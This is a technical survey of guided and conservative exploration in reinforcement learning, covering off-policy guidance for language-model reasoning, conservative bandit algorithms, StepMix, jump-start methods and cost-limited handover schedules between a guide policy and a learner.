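Reinforcement learning from a learner's own answers fails if none of them earns a reward. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method, the learner tries each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt is wrong and earns 0, every difference is also 0, and the learner gets no information from that problem.

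*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced one of the eight attempts with a correct solution from a stronger model. When the other seven fail, the average reward is 1/8, so the guide's solution scores 7/8 above it and each failed attempt scores 1/8 below. When the learner solves the problem every time, all the differences are zero again and the guide's solution has no effect. The guide's influence therefore fades as the learner improves. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with little mathematical training, could learn from its own attempts alone on easy problems, but on hard ones its reward fell to zero. With the guide's solutions, its reward rose steadily on both.

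On a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method, LUFFY, also appeared to beat the usual sequence of imitating the guide's solutions first and practising alone afterwards. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, showed that software errors had weakened the comparison. The more serious one made the imitation stage discard most of the corrections computed from each batch. With the errors fixed, the order reversed:

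| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on six maths tests, Yan and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Own attempts only | 45.5 | not tested |
| Guide's solutions only | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| Seven own attempts and one guide solution | 50.1 | 46.3 |
| Guide's solutions, then own attempts | 48.2 | 57.0 |

The best published result for any mixed method in the comparison was 53.2. For Llama, the sequence scored 43.7 and the best mixed method 21.5. After imitation, the model could already solve about 60% of the training problems when it began practising alone, whereas the mixed methods started near zero and improved slowly. LUFFY's result of 46.3 comes from a single run, but its gap from the sequence is large compared with the variation between runs of the sequence.

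The guide's solutions are also essential when the learner lacks a fact. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) points out that a model being taught new facts often never produces them in its own attempts, so there is nothing to reward. A learner that sometimes succeeds may need much less help. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) found that giving guidance only when all attempts failed worked better than giving it always or whenever fewer than 25% succeeded. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) uses a similar rule for programs that operate graphical interfaces, inserting a recorded guide solution only after every attempt has failed.

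Waiting for total failure is reasonable when a failure is a wrong answer to a maths problem, but when a failure could be a collision, the guide has to step in sooner, even if the learner would have learned more by continuing.

### What the learner forgets

A model that learns something new often gets worse at what it could already do. For safe exploration, this could mean losing careful habits learned from the guide. Several studies have found that training a model on its own outputs reduces this forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared four training methods on science questions, varying whether the model learned from its own answers and whether it also learned from examples of wrong ones. The methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they included wrong examples. The study also found that forgetting could be predicted from how far the model's behaviour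 on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found that on-policy methods, which train a model on its own outputs, cause less forgetting than imitation.

A small amount of a model's own data can also prevent most of the drop in its scores on earlier tasks. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model learned a series of tasks one after another, and its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.93 points. Mixing in its own answers to earlier tasks, with a replay budget of 10%, reduced the drop to 0.65 points. With a budget of 1%, the drop was 2.29 points, 46% smaller than with a tuned version of ordinary replay.

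The data has to stay up to date, however. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on a fixed set of its own answers, and it got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. According to the company, any finite set of answers differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so the first updates change the model, and it then learns from an earlier version of itself. The copied Atari network learned in much the same way.

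Piskorz and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers did not consistently protect its performance on unrelated tests. Across seven such tests, performance changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at a low learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at a high one, and who wrote the answers made only a modest difference. This does not refute the earlier studies, because the models were small and learned from a guide's probabilities rather than from rewards. The findings may even be compatible, since a high learning rate also tends to move a model further from where it started.

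## What it costs to stay close to a cautious baseline

The experiments in the last section set no limit on harm, but some theorists fix in advance how much worse than an existing policy the learner may perform, then calculate how much reward it loses by staying within that limit. They call this conservative exploration, and the existing policy, which is the guide, a baseline. Most of this work defines harm as lost reward, with no separate cost signal, and the amount of reward lost to caution depends on that choice.

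### Nine safe rounds for one experiment

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company whose manager wants to try out new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point. They model this as a multi-armed bandit, which is a reinforcement learning problem with only one state. In each round the learner picks one of several options and sees the reward of that option alone. One option is the current website, which plays the part of the guide and earns a known average of μ₀ per round. The other A options are untested. After every round t, the expected rewards so far must satisfy

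total expected reward ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t

where α is the share that the company can afford to lose, in this case 0.1.

A round on the current website earns μ₀, but the requirement rises by only (1 − α)μ₀, so the company saves αμ₀. An untested option may pay nothing, and trying it then uses up (1 − α)μ₀ of the savings. If m guide rounds come before the first trial, the requirement still holds after a trial that pays nothing when

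mμ₀ ≥ (1 − α)μ₀(m + 1), or m ≥ (1 − α)/α

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) gives an algorithm that tries an untested option only if, even with a reward of zero, the learner's total would not fall below 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned. The learner must therefore play the baseline for nine rounds before its first untested option when α = 0.1, and for 99 rounds when α = 0.01.

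The ratio of nine guide rounds to one trial holds only if trials yield no reward. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the guide's option yields 0.5 on average, one alternative yields 0.6 and three others yield 0.4. With α = 0.1, the required total reward rises by 0.45 per round. Trying a poor option reduces the learner's surplus over this requirement by 0.05 on average, which one guide round restores. Trying the good one adds 0.15 on average, three times as much as a guide round. The learner must still rely heavily on the guide in the early rounds because it doesn't yet know what the alternatives yield and has to allow for the worst.

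The company learns nothing while it waits through those nine rounds, because it already knows what its website earns and a visitor who sees the old page reveals nothing about the new ones. Du and colleagues make the same point about their default option.

This changes if the guide sometimes picks each option, since the guide's rounds then help the learner too. Under this assumption, *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) shows that the expected loss relative to the guide can be made to grow at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. It cites a 2025 result by Müller and colleagues that bounds this loss by a constant under the same assumption, even if an adversary sets the rewards.

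### Spending the savings as they come in

A company could first save enough to cover everything the learner might lose in the whole run, then let it experiment freely. Wu and colleagues call this plan BudgetFirst. In their analysis, the wait before experimenting grows with the length of the run because the possible losses do too.

Their own algorithm, Conservative UCB, alternates between building up a margin of reward with the guide's option and using that margin to explore. It builds on UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method that computes a range of plausible averages for each option and picks the option whose range reaches highest. An option with few trials has a wide range, so UCB soon tries it. Before playing the option UCB proposes, Conservative UCB estimates the total reward pessimistically, using the lowest plausible average for that option and for every other option it has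 tried except the guide's. If the estimate meets the requirement, it plays the proposed option. Otherwise it plays the guide's option for a round and checks again.

Over n rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

√(An) + A/(αμ₀)

In Conservative UCB, caution adds a fixed amount to the worst-case regret of ordinary UCB. In the analysis of BudgetFirst, caution instead multiplies that regret by 1/(αμ₀). With four untested options, α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the worst-case regret of ordinary UCB is 200 for 10,000 rounds and 2,000 for a million. Conservative UCB adds 80 to each figure, whereas BudgetFirst multiplies each by 20.

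Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an added regret of this order in the worst case. Their proof requires the company to meet its target only at the end of the run, so in theory enforcing the target in every round adds no further regret. They warn that it does in practice, because the learner can't explore early. In their simulations, an algorithm that had to meet the target only in the last round had much lower regret than Conservative UCB. Regret can also be far below the worst case. If the current website is nearly the best and most alternatives are clearly worse, the learner soon discards those alternatives, and even the guide rounds add little regret.

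Conservative UCB is more cautious than its constraint requires. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated a version that could check exactly whether it was meeting the constraint. Its regret was almost the same as unrestricted UCB's. The original stayed on the guide's option for so long mostly because its estimate of its own performance so far was imprecise.

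CLUCB2 makes two changes to the earlier algorithm, in a setting where a list of features describes each option. First, it adds up the rewards it has actually received and subtracts a margin for luck, instead of assuming the lowest plausible average for every past choice. This margin is smaller than the old one by roughly the square root of the number of features. Second, when the option UCB ranks highest is too risky, CLUCB2 looks for the most promising option that its surplus reward can cover, instead of automatically falling back on the guide. It may therefore learn something in a round it would otherwise have spent waiting.

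The proven regret is of the same order as before, so the evidence for these changes comes from experiments, in which CLUCB2 did better than earlier algorithms on both synthetic and real-world problems. Garcelon and colleagues also relaxed the constraint, reasoning that a manager may look at the figures only every few days. The less often the constraint is checked, the closer the regret comes to that of an unrestricted learner.

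### Why savings are no use when every episode must be safe

In a bandit, going back to the guide always rebuilds the savings. But a robot's last action may have left it in a corner where even the guide will earn little for a while. The same group (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues) raises this problem in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It disappears if the task consists of episodes that all start in the same way, because the learner can then build savings in some episodes and use them in others. The learner can also now learn from the guide's rounds, because the paper's algorithm estimates how the environment behaves and can use any step for this, whoever chose the action.

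But a requirement on the total still lets the learner earn nothing in the tenth episode if the guide ran the first nine. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, object that an episode is often a complete run in the physical world. If a robot learning to walk falls and breaks in one episode, its good record in earlier ones doesn't help. They therefore require that, with high probability, the policy used in every episode has an expected reward above a fixed minimum. Reward from earlier episodes doesn't count towards this minimum, so saving it up is pointless. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) sets an equally strict rule for bandits, with a minimum for each round.

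The price of this rule depends on six quantities, shown here with the values of a small example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Steps in an episode | 10 |
| S | Number of states | 20 |
| A | Number of actions in each state | 4 |
| K | Number of episodes | varies |
| Δ₀ | Best possible expected reward per episode, minus the guide's | 2 |
| κ | The guide's expected reward per episode, minus the required minimum | 0.5 |

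The reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Suppose the guide earns 5 per episode, the best policy earns 7, and the learner must never use a policy that earns less than 4.5 on average.

Li and colleagues' algorithm, StepMix, meets the requirement by dividing each episode between the guide and the learner. It first uses all past steps to estimate how the environment behaves. From this estimate it computes an optimistic policy, which picks the action with the highest plausible value in each state, much as UCB does. It then forms H + 1 combinations of the two policies, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The guide acts for the first h steps and the optimistic policy acts for the rest, with h running from 0 to H.

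For each combination, StepMix calculates a pessimistic estimate of the expected reward and finds the smallest h for which this estimate reaches the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 4.5, and the estimate is 4.6 if the guide acts for six steps and 4.2 if it acts for five. The six-step estimate exceeds the minimum by 0.1, a quarter of the difference between the two estimates. The guide therefore acts for five steps, the optimistic policy chooses the sixth action with probability 1/4, and the learner is in control from the seventh step on. This makes the pessimistic estimate exactly 4.5. If there is too little data for even the guide's own estimate to reach the minimum, the guide acts for the whole episode.

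The learner thus takes over the end of the episode first, then earlier steps as the estimates improve. Yang, Simão and colleagues used the reverse order, with the learner acting first.

A simpler variant, EpsMix, randomly picks either the guide or the optimistic policy before each episode and uses it throughout, with probabilities that keep the pessimistic average at the minimum. It has the same theoretical guarantee, but the expected reward may be below 4.5 in episodes that use the optimistic policy. Someone worried about a robot breaking would therefore probably prefer StepMix.

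### The price in a small example

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what nobody can avoid paying under the weaker rule, which restricts only the running total. After t episodes, a good unrestricted learner has lost about C√t compared with the best policy, where C² = H³SA. The required minimum is Δ₀ + κ per episode below the best policy. The learner's shortfall against the requirement is therefore

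C√t − (Δ₀ + κ)t

This rises at first, reaches a peak of C²/(4(Δ₀ + κ)), and then falls because the learner has become better than the requirement. The guide's savings only have to cover the peak. Each guide episode saves κ, so the guide has to run about H³SA/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) episodes, leaving out the factor of 4. Each of these loses Δ₀ compared with the best policy, which gives an added regret of

H³SAΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀))

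In the example H³SA is 80,000. The guide has to run 64,000 episodes, and the added regret is 128,000.

The peak also explains why BudgetFirst's regret looked so high. Wu and colleagues had it build up enough budget to cover the entire run, but the shortfall stops growing long before the run ends. Yang, Wu and colleagues show that an algorithm that runs the guide for a fixed number of episodes and then learns without restriction achieves the best possible order of regret. This algorithm requires Δ₀ in advance, but they also give a version that doesn't.

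In the formal setting, handing an episode to the guide yields a fixed reward, ends the episode immediately, and teaches the learner nothing. The bound may therefore overstate how much reward a learner loses by staying close to the baseline if it can learn about the environment from the guide's steps.

For StepMix, under the stricter rule, Li and colleagues summarise the regret as

√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ₀/κ²

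The first term is the usual regret of a good unrestricted learner. The added term is 640,000 in the example, five times the unavoidable 128,000. This ratio is 1 + Δ₀/κ, which grows as the tolerance κ shrinks, although the paper describes the difference as a small constant factor. Nobody has shown how much of the difference comes from the stricter rule and how much from the algorithm.

The ordinary term grows with the number of episodes and eventually overtakes the added one:

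| κ | Unavoidable added regret, total restricted | Ordinary term overtakes it after | StepMix's added regret, every episode restricted | Ordinary term overtakes it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 762,000 | 7.3 million episodes | 16 million | 3.2 billion episodes |
| 0.5 | 128,000 | 205,000 episodes | 640,000 | 5.1 million episodes |
| 1 | 53,000 | 36,000 episodes | 160,000 | 320,000 episodes |

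Doubling κ from 0.5 to 1 cuts StepMix's added regret to a quarter and makes the crossover come 16 times sooner. A designer can double κ this way by accepting a minimum of 4 instead of 4.5, or by finding a guide that earns 5.5 instead of 5.

The full theorem is less favourable than the summary. Its added term is H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ), and the second part is larger unless κ is below 1/S, which is 0.05 here. For κ = 0.5, the second part is 6.4 million. With both parts included, the ordinary term takes about 620 million episodes to match the added term.

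Li and colleagues conclude that the strict rule doesn't compromise learning, and in the long run this is right. By the shorter formula with κ = 0.5, the added term makes up about 2% of the total regret after ten billion episodes, but 69% after a million. For roughly the first 410,000 episodes, the formula's guarantee is weaker than what a designer could get by running the guide every time, which loses 2 per episode.

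The guide accumulates a regret of 640,000 over 320,000 episodes. At 60 decisions a second, the rate of Wendl and colleagues' race car, those episodes would take about 15 hours. That may be acceptable for a task with 20 states, but the figure grows in proportion to the number of states and with the cube of the episode's length. Training may never last that long on hardware, though it can in a simulator.

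These figures leave out constants and describe the worst case, so they are not forecasts. Li and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern on a much smaller scale. In random tasks with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix and EpsMix first performed at the guide's level, then moved away from it and converged to the best policy without ever breaking the minimum. An unrestricted learner also reached the best policy but broke the minimum in early episodes. When the minimum was higher, StepMix and EpsMix took longer to depart from the guide. A better guide improved results throughout.

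They also covered the case in which the designer has no guide, only recordings of an unknown safe policy. StepMix can then start from a policy learned from the recordings. The number of recordings needed is proportional to 1/κ², where κ is now the margin by which the recorded policy exceeded the minimum, so a policy that barely exceeded it requires many recordings.

### Exploring before anyone has set a task

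Some learners explore first and receive their task later, as the guide of Yang, Simão and colleagues does. Regret can't be measured without a reward, so theorists count the episodes a learner needs before it can find a policy within ε of the best for any reward function. Huang, Yang and Liang study this problem with a separate cost signal and a cost limit in every episode in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (2022).

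SWEET begins with a guide whose expected cost is at least κ below the limit. The guide acts alone until the learner's model of the environment predicts the guide's cost accurately enough. After that, SWEET considers only policies whose cost is within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate, and runs the one with the most uncertain model predictions. It can learn enough about a risky policy without following it in every episode, because a mixture that follows the risky policy in a small share of episodes and the guide in the rest can stay within the limit on average and still visit the states the risky policy would reach.

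If only the exploration has to be safe, the number of episodes is at most of the order

(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

where Δ is the gap between the cost limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. The total reward and total cost of an episode are both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Without a safety limit the figure is HS²A/ε². The guide's margin κ appears only in a term that doesn't depend on ε, so it hardly matters when the designer wants high accuracy.

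The "nearly no additional" in the title leaves out the factor 1/Δ². Suppose the limit is 0.25, the guide's cost is 0.15 and the safest policy's is 0.05. Then κ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, and for ε = 0.01 the bound is about 25 times as high as without the limit, nearly all because of Δ. Since no cost can be below zero, Δ cannot be larger than the limit. The Safety Gym limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is 0.025 on this scale, which makes the factor at least 1,600. A better method or analysis might lower this upper bound, but the current result gives little information about tight limits, which matter most in dangerous work. If the later task has its own safety limit, the bound gains another factor of this kind.

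### When harm is a separate cost

Caution reduces StepMix's total reward by a fixed amount because the algorithm uses reward to measure both performance and safety. As the learner approaches the best policy, its reward rises further above the required minimum, until the restriction no longer affects it. If a separate cost signal measures safety, the best permitted policy may lie exactly at the cost limit, and the learner then has to be careful for as long as it learns.

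Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, calculate the price in this case. Costs in their setting vary randomly around fixed averages, rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, and the expected cost must stay within the limit in every episode. Let κ again be the guide's margin below the cost limit, and let M be the largest margin that any policy has. Leaving out logarithms and the size of the task, the best achievable regret is of the order

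√K/M + 1/(κM)

The term that grows with the number of episodes K is now divided by the margin M, so a narrow margin makes it larger. To prove that this is unavoidable, Zuo and Stradi construct a high-reward action whose average cost is either exactly at the limit or about 1/√K above it. The learner can't reliably tell which in K episodes. To be safe, it has to choose a worse action with a probability of about 1/(M√K) in every episode, which adds up to about √K/M over K episodes.

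Regret still grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Wendl and colleagues also prove this for their method, under a cost limit that holds throughout learning.

Zuo and Stradi's algorithm replaces the guide it starts with. It first looks for a policy further below the cost limit, mixing each candidate with the old guide so that every episode stays within the limit in expectation. Once it finds a policy with a margin of at least M/2, it uses that policy as the new guide. The larger margin can offset the risk of more experiments, so the learner gets to act for itself more often.

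With κ = 0.1, M = 0.5 and K = one million episodes, staying with the original guide gives a regret of the order of √K/κ, or 10,000. Searching for a safer guide first reduces this to about 2,000, plus 20 for the search. The new guide may be worse at the task than the original, but that matters less the longer training lasts, because the learner needs the guide less and less.

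## Setting the learner's share in advance

The simplest handover rules decide before an episode begins whether the guide or the learner will act. EpsMix, for example, picks one policy for the whole episode. This also works under a cost limit, where the share of episodes the learner may run depends on only two averages.

### How many episodes the learner may run

Suppose the learner runs a random share p of the episodes and the guide runs the rest. If a guide episode costs G on average and a learner episode costs L, the average over all episodes is pL + (1 − p)G. The largest p that keeps this within the limit d is

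p = (d − G) / (L − G)

The numerator is the guide's margin below the limit, and the denominator is the extra cost of having the learner run an episode instead of the guide. The formula applies while the guide's cost is below the limit and the learner's is above it. Once the learner's cost is within the limit, the learner can run every episode.

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* reports costs per episode in simulated highway driving of 0.25 for the guide and 1.96 for the untrained learner. With an assumed limit of 0.5, the learner may run 0.25/1.71, or about 15%, of the episodes. When its cost has fallen to 1, it may run a third of them, and at 0.6, about 71%. Most of the increase therefore comes late, when the learner is already nearly safe enough to act alone.

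The formula treats both costs as known. If the guide's true cost were 0.35 instead of 0.25, the correct share would be 9%, and a designer who gave the learner 15% would get an average cost of about 0.59. Using a pessimistic estimate of each cost would be safer. Even a rough estimate of the learner's cost is hard to get, because that cost changes during training and measuring it requires letting the learner act.

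An average cost can also fail to reflect disasters that are rare or that the cost doesn't measure. The cost in the driving example measures how closely the car follows or leads other vehicles, not whether it crashes. The untrained learner crashed in 75% of its episodes and the guide in 1%. If the learner ran 15% of the episodes and the guide ran the rest, about 12% of all episodes would end in a crash, even though the average cost would be exactly at the limit.

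As with EpsMix, the guarantee holds only on average over both policies. Every episode that the untrained learner runs has an expected cost almost four times the limit, so a designer who wants each policy to stay within the limit on its own can't give this learner any whole episodes.

A 15% share might still be enough to learn from, because the passive Atari networks did much better when 10% to 20% of their training data came from their own actions. But a crash ends the episode in this simulator, so the learner would probably get less than 15% of the steps.

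### A fixed schedule

A designer can avoid estimating costs by reducing the guide's share on a schedule. Yang and colleagues tested a linear schedule, in which the guide's probability of acting starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after every round of training. That amount depends on the planned length of the run.

The random draw that decides whether the learner or the guide acts can take place at every step or once per episode. Suppose the learner's probability of acting has reached 10%. With a draw at every step, the chance that it chooses five given actions in a row is 1 in 100,000, so it sees what happens after a single departure from the guide's path but almost never where its own policy leads. With one draw per episode, it runs about one episode in ten from start to finish. Yang and colleagues begin with draws at every step and gradually move to draws per episode. This probably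 keeps early mistakes small, because the guide can usually correct a wrong action at the next step.

Under this schedule, the learner collects few samples of its own early on. If the guide's probability of acting reaches zero only at the end of training, the learner chooses about 5% of the actions in the first tenth of training.

A timetable also doesn't adjust to how well the learner is doing. In the driving example, with one draw per episode, the learner's cost must fall to 1.25 before it can run a quarter of the episodes, to 0.75 before it can run half, and to 0.58 before it can run three quarters. A linear schedule is therefore a forecast of how fast the learner will become safe. If the learner improves more slowly than forecast, training breaks the limit, and if it improves faster, the guide takes steps that the learner could have taken safely. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, linear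 decay did worse than handing over after the first cost, and it failed to keep training safe in the two harder environments.

### Letting the guide play the opening

Both rules so far accept the guide's steps only because they keep the learner safe. But a beginner that never gets near a reward may need those steps to learn at all. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule for this situation. The guide plays the first h steps of every episode and the learner plays the rest. At first, h is the number of steps the guide needs on average to complete the task. The training program regularly tests the guide and learner together, and lowers h by a fixed amount when the average of recent tests is close enough to the best so far. This continues until h is zero and the learner acts alone.

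The learner therefore learns the task backwards. A robot crossing a room would first practise the last metre to the goal, then the last two metres, and so on. The handover point is fixed within each episode and moves between episodes only as results improve, not on a timetable.

A combination lock shows how much this can help. At each of H steps, the learner chooses between two actions, one of which is right, and it gets a reward only if all H choices are right. A common way to explore is ε-greedy, in which the learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. If all its estimates start at zero, they stay equal until it first gets the reward, so until then it guesses at every step. The chance of guessing right H times is 1/2ᴴ, so the first reward takes 2ᴴ episodes on average. For H = 20, that is about a million.

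If a guide takes the right action 90% of the time, it gets through the first 19 steps in 13.5% of episodes, and the learner then has to guess only the last action. The first reward comes after about 15 episodes on average. Once the learner knows the last action, it can take over one step earlier and again has only one new action to find. By repeating this, the learner can eventually open the lock every time, while the guide alone opens it in 12% of episodes.

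### What the guide has to reach

The general result needs a coverage assumption, which is that at every step the best policy is at most C times as likely as the guide to be in any given state. In the 20-step lock, the best policy always reaches the last step and the guide reaches it in 13.5% of episodes, so C is about 7.4. The assumption concerns only which states the guide visits, so the guide can take wrong actions there. This makes it weaker than the usual assumption for learning from recordings, which also requires the guide to have tried the best policy's actions.

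Under this assumption, Uchendu and colleagues show that even ε-greedy exploration avoids exponential growth. With S states and A actions, the number of episodes needed to come within η of the best expected reward is at most of the order

C³H⁷SA/η³

The bound is polynomial in H, but doubling the episode length multiplies it by 128. C can also grow with H. A guide that is right 90% of the time reaches the last step of a 100-step lock in only one episode in 34,000, so C is exponential in H in this example. The proof also covers a simplified version of the method, in which the learner works on one step at a time and leaves its later choices unchanged.

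Optimistic methods such as UCB can learn in a polynomial number of episodes without a guide, but they have to estimate how uncertain each value is, which is hard with large neural networks and camera images.

The assumption is a problem for safe exploration. If a cautious guide always avoids a narrow gap on the best route, C is infinite and the bound no longer applies. Uchendu and colleagues describe an extreme case, a guide deliberately trained to stand still in a small maze. Such a guide might well have a perfect safety record, but until it stops acting, the learner could learn more slowly than it would by exploring at random.

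### Results with few recordings and with many

Uchendu and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot that has to find its way through a maze. They trained a guide on recorded steps with IQL, a method that avoids estimating the values of actions missing from the recordings. They then compared a million further steps of ordinary IQL training with the same number of steps using the jump-start. In a variant, they drew the handover point at random for each episode instead of moving it earlier. The average scores in one medium-sized maze, over 20 runs, were:

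| Recorded steps | No jump-start | Handover moves earlier | Random handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 17 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 33 | 87 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 93 | 91 | 88 |

The guide was presumably too poor to help the learner with 1,000 recorded steps, and with a million, ordinary training worked well enough without it.

The same pattern appeared when a simulated robot arm had to pick up any object from a camera image. With 20 demonstrations, imitation succeeded in 19% of attempts and a standard Q-learning method in none, but adding a jump-start to the Q-learning method raised its success rate to 91%. With 20,000 demonstrations, every method reached at least 92%. The jump-start can also make results worse. When a robot hand had to open a door and 100,000 recorded steps were available, ordinary training scored 50 and training with the jump-start scored 29.

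The guide need not know the exact task, and in safe exploration it often doesn't. In an experiment by Uchendu and colleagues, the learner had to pick up a particular object, and its guide was a policy that could pick up any object. The guide chose the right object only 5% of the time, by chance, but the learner did much better with it than with no guide.

In the maze with 100,000 recorded steps, a learner that started from scratch scored 87, and one that started as a copy of the guide scored 22. With a million recorded steps, a copy did better in some mazes. The collapse of the copied Atari networks can therefore also happen outside games, although the jump-start lets the learner collect plenty of its own data.

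Uchendu and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from the states the guide reaches rather than the order in which the learner meets them. The arm results support this, because random handovers were slower at first but led to similar final results. But in the maze, random handovers scored far lower, at least with few recordings. Moving the handover too soon also seems to hurt. In a large maze, the average score was about 70 when h fell only after results matched the best so far, and 54 when it could also fall after results up to 15% lower. Each average comes from only three runs with different settings.

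### Landing a rocket

The method can work even with a guide that nearly always fails. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a detailed simulation of a rocket that starts about two kilometres up, falling at around 300 metres per second. The rocket had to touch down within five metres of the target in each horizontal direction, at no more than one metre per second, in a wind that the controller couldn't measure. The guide, an existing controller, managed this in 8% of attempts. It usually kept the rocket stable on the way down but missed the final requirements.

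Jiang and colleagues trained the learner with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used on-policy method, and criticized both earlier versions of the jump-start. Moving the handover earlier in stages can start the learner in states it has never seen. An on-policy learner has no buffer of old steps to soften the change, so it may forget what it knew. If the handover is random throughout training, the learner too rarely starts at the beginning of an episode, where it must start after training.

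Their version combines the two. The program draws the handover point at random between zero and an upper bound, and lowers the bound slightly after each round in which at least 30% of landings succeed. The starting states therefore change gradually, and by the end the learner flies every landing from the top. The resulting policy became the guide for a second learner, which also had to move the controls smoothly. The second learner succeeded in 97% of a million test landings.

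PPO without a guide learned nothing useful from the same rewards, and performance with random handovers improved at first but then stalled. Jiang and colleagues did not run the version with stages because they considered it incompatible with PPO. Rewarding near misses and ending hopeless attempts early also contributed to the rise from 8% to 97%, since both changes probably helped every method that used them.

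In this experiment, the program recorded only what happened after the handover, so the learner never trained on the guide's steps. Those steps were useful only for where they left the rocket. Guide samples can therefore be worth more only in a narrower sense. They help when the learner can't reach a reward alone but can reach one from states the guide brings it to. Even then, it learns from its own samples there. The advantage shrinks as the learner becomes able to reach those states itself, and there may be none if the recordings already cover good states and actions densely.

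The training is still unsafe, because the learner takes over for the final approach, the most dangerous part of a landing, while it is a beginner. In a simulator, a crash wastes only computing time.

### Schedules that adjust themselves

In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) mainly wanted to avoid an early drop in performance while improving a good existing policy. When they continued to train such policies with a standard method, performance fell to nearly random in two of three simulated robot tasks before it recovered. A jump-start greatly reduced these drops. They reason that a departure from the guide early in an episode can spoil everything that follows, whereas one near the end leaves little time for harm. This is plausible for lost reward, but it fails when the last steps are the dangerous ones.

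Wang and colleagues also object that designers must find the right pace for the handover by trial and error in the real environment. They compare this to tuning a hospital's heating controller while patients are in the building. Their Automatic Jump-Start instead chooses between the two policies at each step using a running estimate of performance, and it did about as well as a jump-start whose settings they had tuned.

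*Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) uses a large model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Running the model takes a lot of computation, so it gives only occasional hints about the direction of movement. The program switches the hints off when the reward reaches 3, because runs that passed 3 went on to learn reliably, while stuck runs stayed at about 2. A designer would have to find a new threshold for a task with a different reward.

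*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the training program learn the guide's share. The program divides each episode into blocks of equal length and randomly picks who acts in each one. The choice does not depend on the state, so the guide and the learner start their blocks from the same mix of situations and can be compared fairly. The program raises the guide's share when the guide's blocks lead to more reward than the learner's by a margin larger than a fixed penalty for using the guide, and lowers it otherwise. Without this penalty, the guide's share would stop falling once the learner had become equally good, and the learner might never act alone.

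Across 34 tasks, this method sped up learning compared with other methods, both with and without a guide, and the guide's share fell to zero as the learner improved. It fell faster when the guide was weaker. That makes sense if the guide is there to speed up learning, but not if the guide is safe but poor at the task. Such a guide would give up control soonest, possibly long before the learner was safe, unless the reward also heavily penalized harm.

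Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, add a cost limit to the jump-start for simulated robot hands. As in the rocket experiment, the program draws the handover point at random below a shrinking upper bound, but the bound follows a timetable. Before the handover, the program also checks at every step how much of the episode's cost limit remains. Suppose the limit is 25 and the hand has used 20. The program estimates the remaining cost after the guide's proposed action and after the learner's, assuming in both cases that the learner acts from then on. If the estimates are 4 and 3, both fit within the remaining 5, and the guide acts as long as the difference between them is within a set margin. If the guide's estimate is 6, the learner acts instead. If neither estimate fits, the program takes the action with the lower one.

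This check is a safeguard for when a guide that learned from recordings meets unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues prove that when the chosen action fits the remaining budget, the cost so far plus the expected remaining cost exceeds the limit by at most the error in the estimate. After the handover point, however, the learner acts regardless of the estimates, and the guide can't step back in if the learner starts to use up the budget.

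## Letting the learner act until a cost occurs

In a jump-start, the guide acts first in each episode and the learner acts alone at the end, where a mistake may do the most harm. Yang and colleagues reversed this order in their method, SaGui (short for "safe guide"). The learner starts every episode, and after the first unsafe event the guide takes over until the episode ends. The designer doesn't have to schedule the switch, because the learner's mistakes determine when it happens.

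### A guide without a task

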